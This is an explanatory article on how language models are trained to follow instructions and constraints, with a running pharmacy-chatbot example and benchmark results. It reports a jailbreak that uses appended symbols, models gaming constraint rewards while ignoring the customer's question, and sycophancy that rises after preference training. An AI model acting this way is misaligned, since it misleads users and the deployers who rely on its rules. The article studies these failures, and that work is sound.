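# Instruction-following training for language models: what it improves and what no one has verified

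## How instruction training works and what a guarantee would be

Instruction training further trains a pretrained language model to do what an instruction asks. It is why a chatbot answers a question, switches to French on request or stays under a word limit. Companies that build products on language models rely on it to keep those products within the limits they set. By most measures it works well, but whether anyone can guarantee that a trained model will follow its instructions on the next prompt depends on the kind of guarantee.

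### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

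$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

where $y_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before the $n$-th. The output for a prompt is a draw from this distribution, so the same prompt sent twice may bring back two different answers. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. That makes an answer repeatable, but it gives no help in foreseeing the answer to a prompt that nobody has tried. Strictly speaking, then, a model has some probability of following an instruction, and that probability can differ from one prompt to the next.

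Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues a text instead of answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a model should not follow "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake", as though the first line had begun a list of requests. Developers correct this in three ways.

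Imitation, which the field calls supervised fine-tuning, starts from a collection of $k$ pairs, each made up of an instruction $x^{(i)}$ and a good response $y^{(i)}$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta\!\left(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\right)$$

The loss is small when the model gives the example responses a high probability. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so this is next-token prediction again, except that only the response tokens count towards the loss and the instruction serves as context. The formula has no term for following a rule. If an instruction sets a limit of 50 words and its example response has 48, the model may learn the limit from many such pairs. But the loss depends on how closely the model matches the example, and it has no separate penalty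 for a 51-word answer.

Preference training uses comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each item consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs directly, with a loss that averages this quantity over the data:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

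Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to $p_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. A constraint in the prompt affects the loss only through the choices of whoever compared the answers. If the prompt sets a limit of 100 words and an annotator prefers a charming answer of 120 words to a dull one of 90, that choice trains the model slightly toward exceeding the limit.

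In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over prompts and sampled answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's distribution drifts from its starting distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers call the reward verifiable when a program computes it by testing the answer.

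Developers now commonly run these stages one after another. The openly documented OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 training recipes go from imitation to direct preference optimization to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A stage can also change behaviour unintentionally. In the same paper's measurements, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after the preference stage, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

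### What the early experiments found

The name "instruction tuning" goes back to *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, a 2021 Google paper by Wei, Bosma and colleagues. They rewrote 62 existing language datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and trained a model of 137 billion parameters on them, which they called FLAN. To find out whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested the model only on types they had kept out of its training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, on 20 of 25 datasets. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training made performance on unseen tasks worse.

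FLAN's tasks were academic ones, such as translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. InstructGPT applied the method to customers' requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs of GPT-3 variants. They trained a reward model on the rankings and then applied reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT models also followed explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3 did, though they did worse when an instruction contained several constraints.

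To test what instruction training adds to a base model, Hewitt and colleagues took 1,030 instruction–response pairs, replaced every instruction with an empty string and trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on the responses alone. A judge model then compared its answers with those of the same model trained on the full pairs. The response-only model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the base model without either training won 2.4%. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining already links requests to answers. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the matching response than to a response for a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, about as often as the instruction-trained model did (77.4%), but it assigned an even higher probability to other kinds of text. Training only on mathematics word problems raised the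 win rate to 23.7%, and training on chess games had no effect.

This seems to conflict with FLAN, because Wei and colleagues had also tried removing the instructions from training and found much worse results on unseen tasks. But the two experiments measured different things. Wei and colleagues scored answers on academic benchmarks, where a model must do exactly the task at hand, while Hewitt and colleagues had a judge rate general quality. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) measured both. Its response-only models also gave answers that people mostly found acceptable, but when instructions were split into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after response-only training and 77% after training on pairs. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the figures were 74% and 79%. So a model can learn to answer helpfully from very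 little, but part of the precision it needs to keep a rule comes from the paired examples.

Hewitt and colleagues found that a model they had trained only on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. Every training example had followed the same unstated constraint, but the model stopped following it when the request looked unlike the training data. Their models were small and the constraint was never put into words, so the result does not settle how well a model would follow a stated rule. The researchers advise developers who adapt a model to a narrow task to test it as they would a general-purpose chatbot.

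### A pharmacy chatbot with three rules

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website and gives it three rules. It must answer in at most 100 words, never print a name from a given list, and give no dosing advice.

The first two are checkable constraints, since a short program can count the words and search the text for the names. The third depends on meaning. "Most people have one with breakfast and another at bedtime" contains no digit and no unit of measurement, yet a customer would learn from it how much to take and when. Only a reader, whether a person or another model, can catch that, and readers differ. In the InstructGPT project, trained contractors who compared answers to the same prompt agreed about 73% of the time. Choosing the better of two answers is more subjective than spotting dosing advice, so the figure is only a rough indication of how much readers would disagree about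 the third constraint.

The standard test for checkable constraints is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of 25 kinds of constraint, including the pharmacy's first two rules, "at most N words" and a ban on listed words. Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for meeting them, and dosing advice would be excluded for the same reason.

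A program can misjudge whether a response meets even a checkable constraint. One example from IFEval asks for an email that ends with a fixed postscript. A model may write the postscript in bold, and a plain text search then fails to find it because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore reports both a strict score, for which the program tests the response as written, and a loose score, for which the response passes if any of eight versions of it passes, for example with the formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. The loose score can wrongly count an answer that is one line too long as a pass, because removing that line brings it within the limit.

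Scores also depend on whether one counts individual constraints or whole prompts. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it satisfied 83.57% of the individual constraints under strict scoring, but it satisfied every constraint in only 76.89% of the prompts. The pharmacy needs to know how often an answer follows all three of its rules. If each rule held in 95% of answers, independently of the others, all three would hold in about 86%.

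Instruction-following scores do not always rise with the general quality of a model's answers. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on selected subsets of the instruction data improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave consistently better IFEval scores. This fits An and colleagues' finding about separate requirements. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a limit of IFEval's design, which is that a program that reads the output can test only what is visible there. For example, if a model is told to read each file individually, the program cannot tell from the text whether it did.

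### Four kinds of claim

The pharmacy's manager now asks whether the chatbot will keep its rules. An engineer can answer that 990 of 1,000 test answers kept all three, a measured compliance rate of 99%, but this rate describes only those 1,000 answers. Nearly all published results, including recent ones, take this form. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested coding agents on 60 tasks, using twelve model builds. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, keeping 85.9% of the applicable rules, and GPT-5.5 ranked second with 83.1%. On rules that went against models' default tendencies, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 78.6%. The choice of test prompts and rules can evidently shift the rate by several points, and readers can't tell from the rate alone how much it should change on other prompts.

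An average-case bound adds that statement, but only for a specified source of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The engineer first chooses the source, such as all questions that customers sent last month, and draws $N$ prompts from it independently. She runs the chatbot on each, counts the $k$ answers that keep the rules, and uses $N$ and $k$ to compute an interval for the true compliance rate over the whole source. With 990 successes in 1,000 draws, the standard method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives roughly 98.2% to 99.5% at 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the procedure, which produces an interval containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. If a new group of customers asks different questions, or someone tries to make the chatbot fail, the interval no longer applies and the engineer has to start again. For the third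 rule, $k$ counts the answers that some reader judged free of dosing advice, so the bound is only as reliable as that reader's judgment.

A worst-case bound drops the source of prompts altogether. Write $F$ for the set of forbidden outputs. The claim is then

$$P(y \in F \mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

and "every" includes prompts that an adversary writes with full knowledge of the system. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, illustrate the need with a health-advice chatbot much like the pharmacy's. It refuses to help with tax fraud, and then produces a five-point plan when the user repeats the request with a string of odd symbols at the end. Last month's customer questions would probably contain nothing of the sort, so an average over them would not register the weakness.

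For a system that handles ten requests a second and may give one unwanted answer a year, Emde and colleagues put the necessary $\varepsilon$ at about one in a billion. An engineer relying on testing alone would need around 3.7 billion test answers without a failure to support that figure, and it would hold only for prompts from the same source. A worst-case bound has to come from a proof, which requires an exact definition of $F$. This is easy for the list of names, but nobody can write out the full set of texts that count as dosing advice. Emde and colleagues face the same difficulty with off-topic answers, so they use a finite sample of forbidden texts and bound the probability of each one separately.

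The engineer's last option is to use software that makes it impossible for the model to break a rule. The software can stop every answer at its hundredth word. It can also give probability zero to any token that would complete a name on the list, which is a simple case of constrained decoding. The manager then has to trust the program rather than the prompt, because even a badly trained model cannot output a listed name. No such program exists for dosing advice, because it would have to recognise dosing advice without error. The pharmacy could perfectly enforce a ban on digits and the word "tablet", but the ban would still allow the sentence about breakfast and bedtime.

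Training alone can show only how often a model follows instructions on a test, and only after someone has run that test. One reason is that each training loss is an average over examples or sampled answers. A low average doesn't limit how badly the model can do on any single prompt, especially one unlike the training data.

A second reason comes from the mathematics of preference training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the reinforcement-learning objective above, the distribution that training would reach if it succeeded perfectly:

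$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this formula, perfect training rescales the starting model's probabilities. If the starting model could print a listed name and the reward for doing so is finite, the trained model can still print it. Training can make that much less likely. If the forbidden answer's reward is $10\beta$ lower than an acceptable answer's, its odds relative to that answer fall by a factor of about 22,000. But to guarantee such a reduction, the engineer would need to know the reward gap for every prompt, including the strange ones, and real training only approximates the formula. A chatbot that always takes the most probable token might never print a listed name, but training doesn't prove that it won't. Emde and colleagues wrote in 2025 that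 no existing safeguard for language models, including training, guaranteed protection against jailbreaks, the prompts that users devise to get around a model's restrictions.

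## Training a model to satisfy constraints on its output

The best argument for training is that no program can enforce some rules, such as the pharmacy's ban on dosing advice. A second model might block a bad answer, but the chatbot would still have to write a good one for the customer. People who favour training want the model to learn from many examples how to answer within the rules, including these.

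Developers expect one round of training to cover rules that nobody has thought of yet. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, wanted a chatbot that would avoid any topic a business names in its prompt. They argued that training a separate model for each forbidden topic would cost too much, so they trained one model on the general task of avoiding a named topic. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that models followed unfamiliar constraints more often after training on a larger and more varied set. If that pattern holds, developers can respond to a failure by adding examples of the kind the model got wrong.

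### Making constraint data

A training example for constraint following needs a prompt, one or more constraints, and a way to test the response. Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary prompts from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and attached up to six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's list of 25 and a new list of 29, with rules such as using no full stops or beginning and ending with the same word. Each constraint has a short program that checks whether the response satisfies it, and a table of conflicts is used to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

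Constraints that software attaches to a prompt at random may not suit it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, instead took 25,000 instructions with good responses and had a language model describe constraints that each response already met, such as constraints on style. A script measured each response and added length limits. Each combination of constraints was therefore at least possible to satisfy, since the existing response did so. After dropping instructions with fewer than two constraints, they had about 22,000 left, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

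*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to instructions with more than ten constraints, which earlier datasets lacked. Nine programs extract measurable properties of a response, such as its number of paragraphs. Language models propose constraints on meaning in ten further categories, and a filter removes any that the response does not meet. Other models then add the chosen constraints to the instruction and write new responses, and models vote on which response to keep. The dataset has 30,000 examples, with a test for each constraint.

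A developer can use the test results in any of the three kinds of training. For imitation, she keeps the responses that pass. For preference training, she pairs a response that passes with one that fails. For reinforcement learning, she uses the test results as the reward.

### From test results to a training signal

Pyatkin and colleagues compute the reward for a response to a prompt with $n$ constraints as a sum:

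$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the result of the program that tests constraint $i$. The developer can make some constraints count for more by adjusting the multiplier $m_i$ and the weight $w_i$. If both equal 1 for every constraint, and each test returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reward is the number of constraints the response meets.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the software compares their rewards with each other. Each response gets an advantage, which is its distance from the group's mean reward in units of the group's standard deviation:

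$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the pharmacy trains its chatbot on three checkable constraints: at most 100 words, no listed name, and the shop's phone number at the end. A customer asks how to store insulin, and the model writes four answers that score 3, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the last one less probable, and gives the two answers equal weight. The two middle answers affect training only through any penalty for drifting from the starting model.

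An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 would give the same four advantages, and training would reinforce an answer that still breaks a rule. If all four answers score the same, whether they all pass or all fail, the group provides no training signal. Agarwal (2026) encountered this problem in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* when training a model to avoid certain ingredients in recipes. With two answers per prompt, about 64% of training steps had no differences in reward. With eight, the share fell to between 38% and 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues used sixteen answers per prompt.

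### Results on familiar and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025 many models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had fitted their models to its 25 constraints, so they built a second test, IFBench, with 58 new ones. These cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, format and copying, plus some custom tasks. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires words whose lengths are all prime numbers. The researchers added the constraints to unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt. The test has 300 prompts and, like IFEval, strict and loose scores. In another version, the model answers freely and then has to rewrite its answer to fit the constraint. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading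 models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The table also gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model rates the general quality of answers.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after its preference stage (starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
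| Starting point plus constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Same, with a mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues report that training raised scores from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The starting scores are those of the finished Tülu 3, but training began from the slightly weaker model in the first row. The 45.9 is probably a mistake, since the paper's results tables give 44.6 for this model and 45.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

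The gain on IFBench is large, but the training and test constraints are not fully separate. Both lists include, in almost the same words, a constraint to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Another training constraint forbids repeating any word, while a similar test constraint limits how often a word may recur. Both of these test constraints belong to the group about words, where the compliance rate rose most, from 7.0% to 48.1%. In the counting group, the rate rose from 45.3% to 53.1%. Some of the rise in the word group may therefore come from practice on near-identical constraints.

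The same test programs can also supply data for preference training, which allowed a direct comparison. Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models and paired answers that met every constraint with answers that broke at least one. Fully compliant answers were scarce. The best of the five models, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, produced one for 26% of the prompts and the weakest for 6%, and the models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts. The researchers ended up with 31,751 usable prompts and trained on them with both methods:

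| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after imitation | Preference training | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after imitation | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after its preference stage | Preference training | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after its preference stage | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher in every comparison, by nine or ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 to 3.4 on IFBench. It was clearly better only on constraints that the model had trained on. None of these runs scored close to the 44.6 of the main experiment, so the choice of algorithm cannot explain most of that gain.

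Other experiments varied the training constraints. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the 29 new ones raised the IFEval score but made less difference on IFBench. Leaving out all constraints on length, or all constraints on keywords, noticeably lowered IFEval scores, while leaving out those on capital letters or on format had little effect.

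The range of limits used in training also mattered. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than a model trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the exact range, and often better. A model trained only on much higher limits may therefore do poorly for a pharmacy that wants answers of at most 100 words.

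The best IFBench scores, 54.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 53.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, came from starting with a base model and having it reason before answering. But the Qwen model, which had no general instruction training, did poorly on two other tests, scoring 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on grade-school mathematics.

### Answers that satisfy the test and not the customer

Constraint training also lowered Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers from before and after the training against the prompt with the constraints removed. It rated the earlier answers higher for both IFEval and IFBench prompts, because the model had learned to prioritize the constraint over the task.

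In one extreme case, a flower shop wants to know which price would maximise its profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, certain keywords, five uses of "interview" and six highlighted passages. The trained model's answer repeats the highlighted keywords over and over and never addresses the price.

The reward is enough to explain this. In the pharmacy example, an answer containing only the phone number scores a perfect 3 because it has fewer than 100 words, contains no listed name and ends with the phone number. The reward doesn't measure whether the customer learns how to store insulin.

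Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a score $S$ from a model trained to predict human preferences. If $V$ is the sum of the constraint rewards, the new reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 was roughly the average score across a large set of instructions. Suppose the answer that scored 3 was the bare phone number and the other three were sensible. The rewards would then change from 3, 2, 2 and 1 to 2.5, 3, 3 and 2, and the advantages would become about −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and −1.51. Training would move the model away from the bare phone number and toward two answers that each break a rule.

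With the mixed reward, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, close to where it started, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, leaving fewer than five of the 19 points that constraint training had added. The mixed-reward run also sampled eight answers per prompt instead of sixteen and stopped after 1,100 steps, so the new reward may not account for the whole loss. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend combining the two signals and leave the best combination to later work.

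### Rewards for constraints of meaning

All of this concerns checkable constraints, and the case for training rests on the others. Peng and colleagues split the work. In their method, VerIF, a program tests length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges everything else. If $C_h$ is the set of checkable constraints and $C_s$ the set of constraints of meaning, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Code}(y, C_h) + \text{LLM}(y, C_s)\right]$$

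Each term is 1 if the response meets every constraint in its set and 0 otherwise, so the reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

A preliminary test supported using programs for checkable constraints and a model judge for constraints of meaning. The researchers gave each kind of checker pairs of responses and had it pick the one that followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only checkable constraints, programs chose correctly in 60.6% of cases and QwQ-32B in 31.5%. For constraints of meaning, QwQ-32B did better than programs, at 48.1% to 13.2%, but was still unreliable.

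Training with this reward raised the IFEval score of an early version of Tülu 3, which had been trained only by imitation, from 68.4% to 84.5% (strict scoring of whole prompts). On CFBench, which tests a broad range of constraint types, the score rose from 63% to 72%. When the researchers removed the judge and rewarded only checkable constraints, the CFBench score fell to 59%, lower than before training. About 78% of the constraints in the training data concerned meaning, so that version of the reward ignored most of them. With the judge alone, the reward rose fastest during training, but the finished model did worse than with both checkers. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to fit or exploit.

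General answer quality did not suffer as it had in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but the model had not yet gone through preference training, the stage where Tülu 3 gains most of its score on that test. A developer therefore can't infer from the rise whether VerIF would preserve the quality of a finished chatbot. In a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

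Judging also takes a lot of computation. As the judge, QwQ-32B occupied eight high-end processors and took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement on 130,000 of its judgements. The replacement ran on one processor, and training with it brought the IFEval score to 80.0%.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions are all you need*, found a way to train a judge without a stronger model to copy. They build up an instruction one constraint at a time, and the model answers each version. Let $o_k$ be its answer when the instruction contains the first $k$ constraints. The answer $o_k$ was written with constraint $c_k$ in view and $o_{k-1}$ without it, so the researchers label the first as meeting $c_k$ and the second as breaking it. A classifier $f$, which estimates the probability that an answer meets a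 constraint, then learns from these labels by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\left(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\right)\right]$$

For the pharmacy's third rule, the classifier would compare answers the chatbot writes with and without the ban on dosing advice, so nobody has to define dosing advice. But the labels are right only if the chatbot already tends to obey the ban when it sees it and to give dosing advice when it doesn't. Three annotators ranked answers to 50 of the instructions, and their rankings closely matched the order the method assumes. The method still relies on GPT-4o to write the constraints.

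During reinforcement learning, the reward is the average score across all constraints. Programs score the constraints they can check, and the classifier's probability is the score for the rest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.9% to 78.9% on IFEval and from 47% to 52% on CFBench. Ren and colleagues compared their classifier with QwQ-32B as a judge. QwQ-32B's rankings matched human rankings better, but it took at least 25 seconds, while the classifier took a fraction of a second. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the classifier scored slightly lower on IFEval than one trained with QwQ-32B (71.7% against 72.5%) and four points lower on CFBench.

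Averaging the scores across constraints gives the model partial credit, which helps it learn from instructions that it can rarely satisfy in full. Guo and colleagues also use an average in training, but in testing they count a response as a success only if it meets every constraint. A response that meets nine of ten constraints therefore earns a reward of 0.9 in training but fails the test. On the hardest of four difficulty levels, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on their examples by imitation met all constraints in 4.5% of cases, and reinforcement learning raised this to 6.5%. Meta's own instruction-trained version scored 3.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison, scored 13.5%.

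The headline figure for the same model, an average of about 32%, is much higher because it also counts partial success, such as meeting only the constraints on meaning. Averaged over the four levels, the share of responses that met every constraint was 9.1% after imitation and 10.9% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B the gain was smaller, from 9.6% to 10.1%. More data and better rewards help with long lists of constraints, but on these tests a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model still breaks at least one constraint in about nine out of ten answers.

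### Constraints on the reasoning itself

Many current models write out a reasoning trace before the final answer, and a user may want to constrain the trace too, for example by requiring it to be in Chinese. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3-32B, which obeyed only 13% of such instructions on ReasonIF, a benchmark with six kinds of rule, including a word limit, a ban on commas and a required format.

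Reinforcement learning gives one reward to a whole trace, which may be long and contain a single misstep. Yakovleva and colleagues correct the misstep instead. The model writes a trace, and an editor (a script for simple rules, GPT-5 for others) finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The model continues from the corrected text until the next violation, and the cycle repeats until the trace complies. Training then minimises

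$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the prompt plus everything up to a violation and $y^{*}$ is the correction. This is the imitation loss again, but it applies only to the corrected spans, which average fewer than two tokens. A penalty keeps the rest of the trace close to the original model. In the offline version the corrections come from a fixed set of traces, while the online version keeps generating new ones as the model changes.

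The online version reached 97% compliance on ReasonIF and the offline version 87%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 64%, and imitating the full corrected traces only 40%. Imitating complete GPT-5 answers reached 92%, but it cut the model's score on olympiad mathematics problems from 61% to 43%, while the online version lowered it only to 59%. With GRPO, compliance stayed at zero for the rule that the reasoning must be in JSON, a structured data format. The untrained model never met this rule, so the groups of sampled answers probably contained no success for training to reinforce, whereas an editor can correct a trace even when every attempt fails.

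The order changed on three kinds of reasoning instruction that training had not covered. The offline version complied in 68% of cases, the online version in 34% and GRPO in 30%. The researchers think the online corrections focused increasingly on the six practised rules as training went on.

They also tried to use control over reasoning to improve final answers, by training the model to write a draft, review it against the constraint and revise it if necessary. On prompts with a single constraint of a type the model had practised, IFEval accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. For other types it went from 93% to 91%, a difference within the noise. The review was the weak point, as the model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a constraint. Of those revisions, 62% succeeded, so about one faulty draft in nine was corrected.

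### Training a model to avoid a topic

The pharmacy's second and third rules are prohibitions, which are awkward for language models because the prompt has to mention what is forbidden. Castricato and colleagues called this the Pink Elephant problem, after the difficulty of not thinking about a pink elephant. A 7-billion-parameter chat model they tested brought up a topic in 33% of test conversations without any instruction and in 36% when told not to.

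Researchers built 162,000 conversations around some 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. In each conversation, a chatbot that should avoid the first of the pair eventually mentions it. A model then criticised that reply and rewrote it to steer back to the permitted topic. The researchers trained with direct preference optimization, using the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original reply as the rejected one. They set $\beta$ fairly high, at 0.5, to keep the rest of the model's behaviour close to what it was before training.

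Before training, a 13-billion-parameter model mentioned the forbidden topic in 34% of conversations, whether or not it was told to avoid it. After training, it did so in 15%, compared with 13% for GPT-4, which had no special training. The test used pairs that were absent from training, so the model had learned something more general than a list of banned topics. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke the model into raising the topic, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer mentions.

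Later work has looked more closely at where prohibitions fail. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied what happens when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is told not to use a word that the context calls for. It found that the instruction lowered the word's probability when the model obeyed, but lowered it much less or not at all when the model failed. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain others. Models that did not know about the ban avoided the forbidden words in only about a quarter to a third of their descriptions. Telling them about it helped a great deal, and reasoning helped further. Without reasoning, accuracy fell to 72.2%.

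A developer can also train a fixed ban into the model, so that the prompt no longer has to mention it. Agarwal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to avoid five ingredients: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Before training, 4% of the model's ingredient lists avoided all five. Afterwards about 90% did, whether Agarwal used imitation or GRPO.

But the model also stopped mentioning the ingredients where they belonged. When asked what a professional chef would put in the traditional dish, the original model named at least one of the five in 93% of cases. The figure was 36% after imitation and 14% after GRPO. The reward had penalised the words wherever they appeared, and the model learned to avoid them everywhere. It also became worse at listing what it avoids, so an operator could not rely on it to report its rules. Blanket suppression may be acceptable for a ban that applies everywhere,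 like the pharmacy's list of names. It would be a poor way to teach the rule on dosing, because a chatbot that avoids every word connected with doses could not tell a customer to check the dose on the label.

Agarwal tried a second reward that favoured avoiding the ingredients when the model spoke for itself and including them when it described a chef's cooking. During training, each behaviour improved only while the other got worse. The final model included the ingredients almost everywhere, and its compliance rate returned to about 3%. The experiment used one small model and a lightweight form of fine-tuning, so a larger model or better data might succeed.

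## Training a model to keep the deployer's rules when a user asks otherwise

In most of the training described so far, the constraint and the request came in one prompt, as if from one person who wanted both. The pharmacy instead writes its rules in advance, before strangers ask their questions. Its rule on dosing advice matters most when a customer wants to know how many tablets to take tonight and so has a reason to argue with it.

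Chat software gives a model text as a series of messages, each marked with a role. In the simplest arrangement, the system message holds the deployer's rules, the user message holds the customer's question, and a tool message holds whatever a search engine or other program sends back. The model reads them as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in next-token prediction gives one message precedence over another. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs.

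Under the hierarchy, the chatbot should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the rules above it. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the chatbot should write in Spanish. If she tells it to forget the rule on dosing, it should ignore that instruction and help with the rest of her question, or refuse if there is nothing else to help with.

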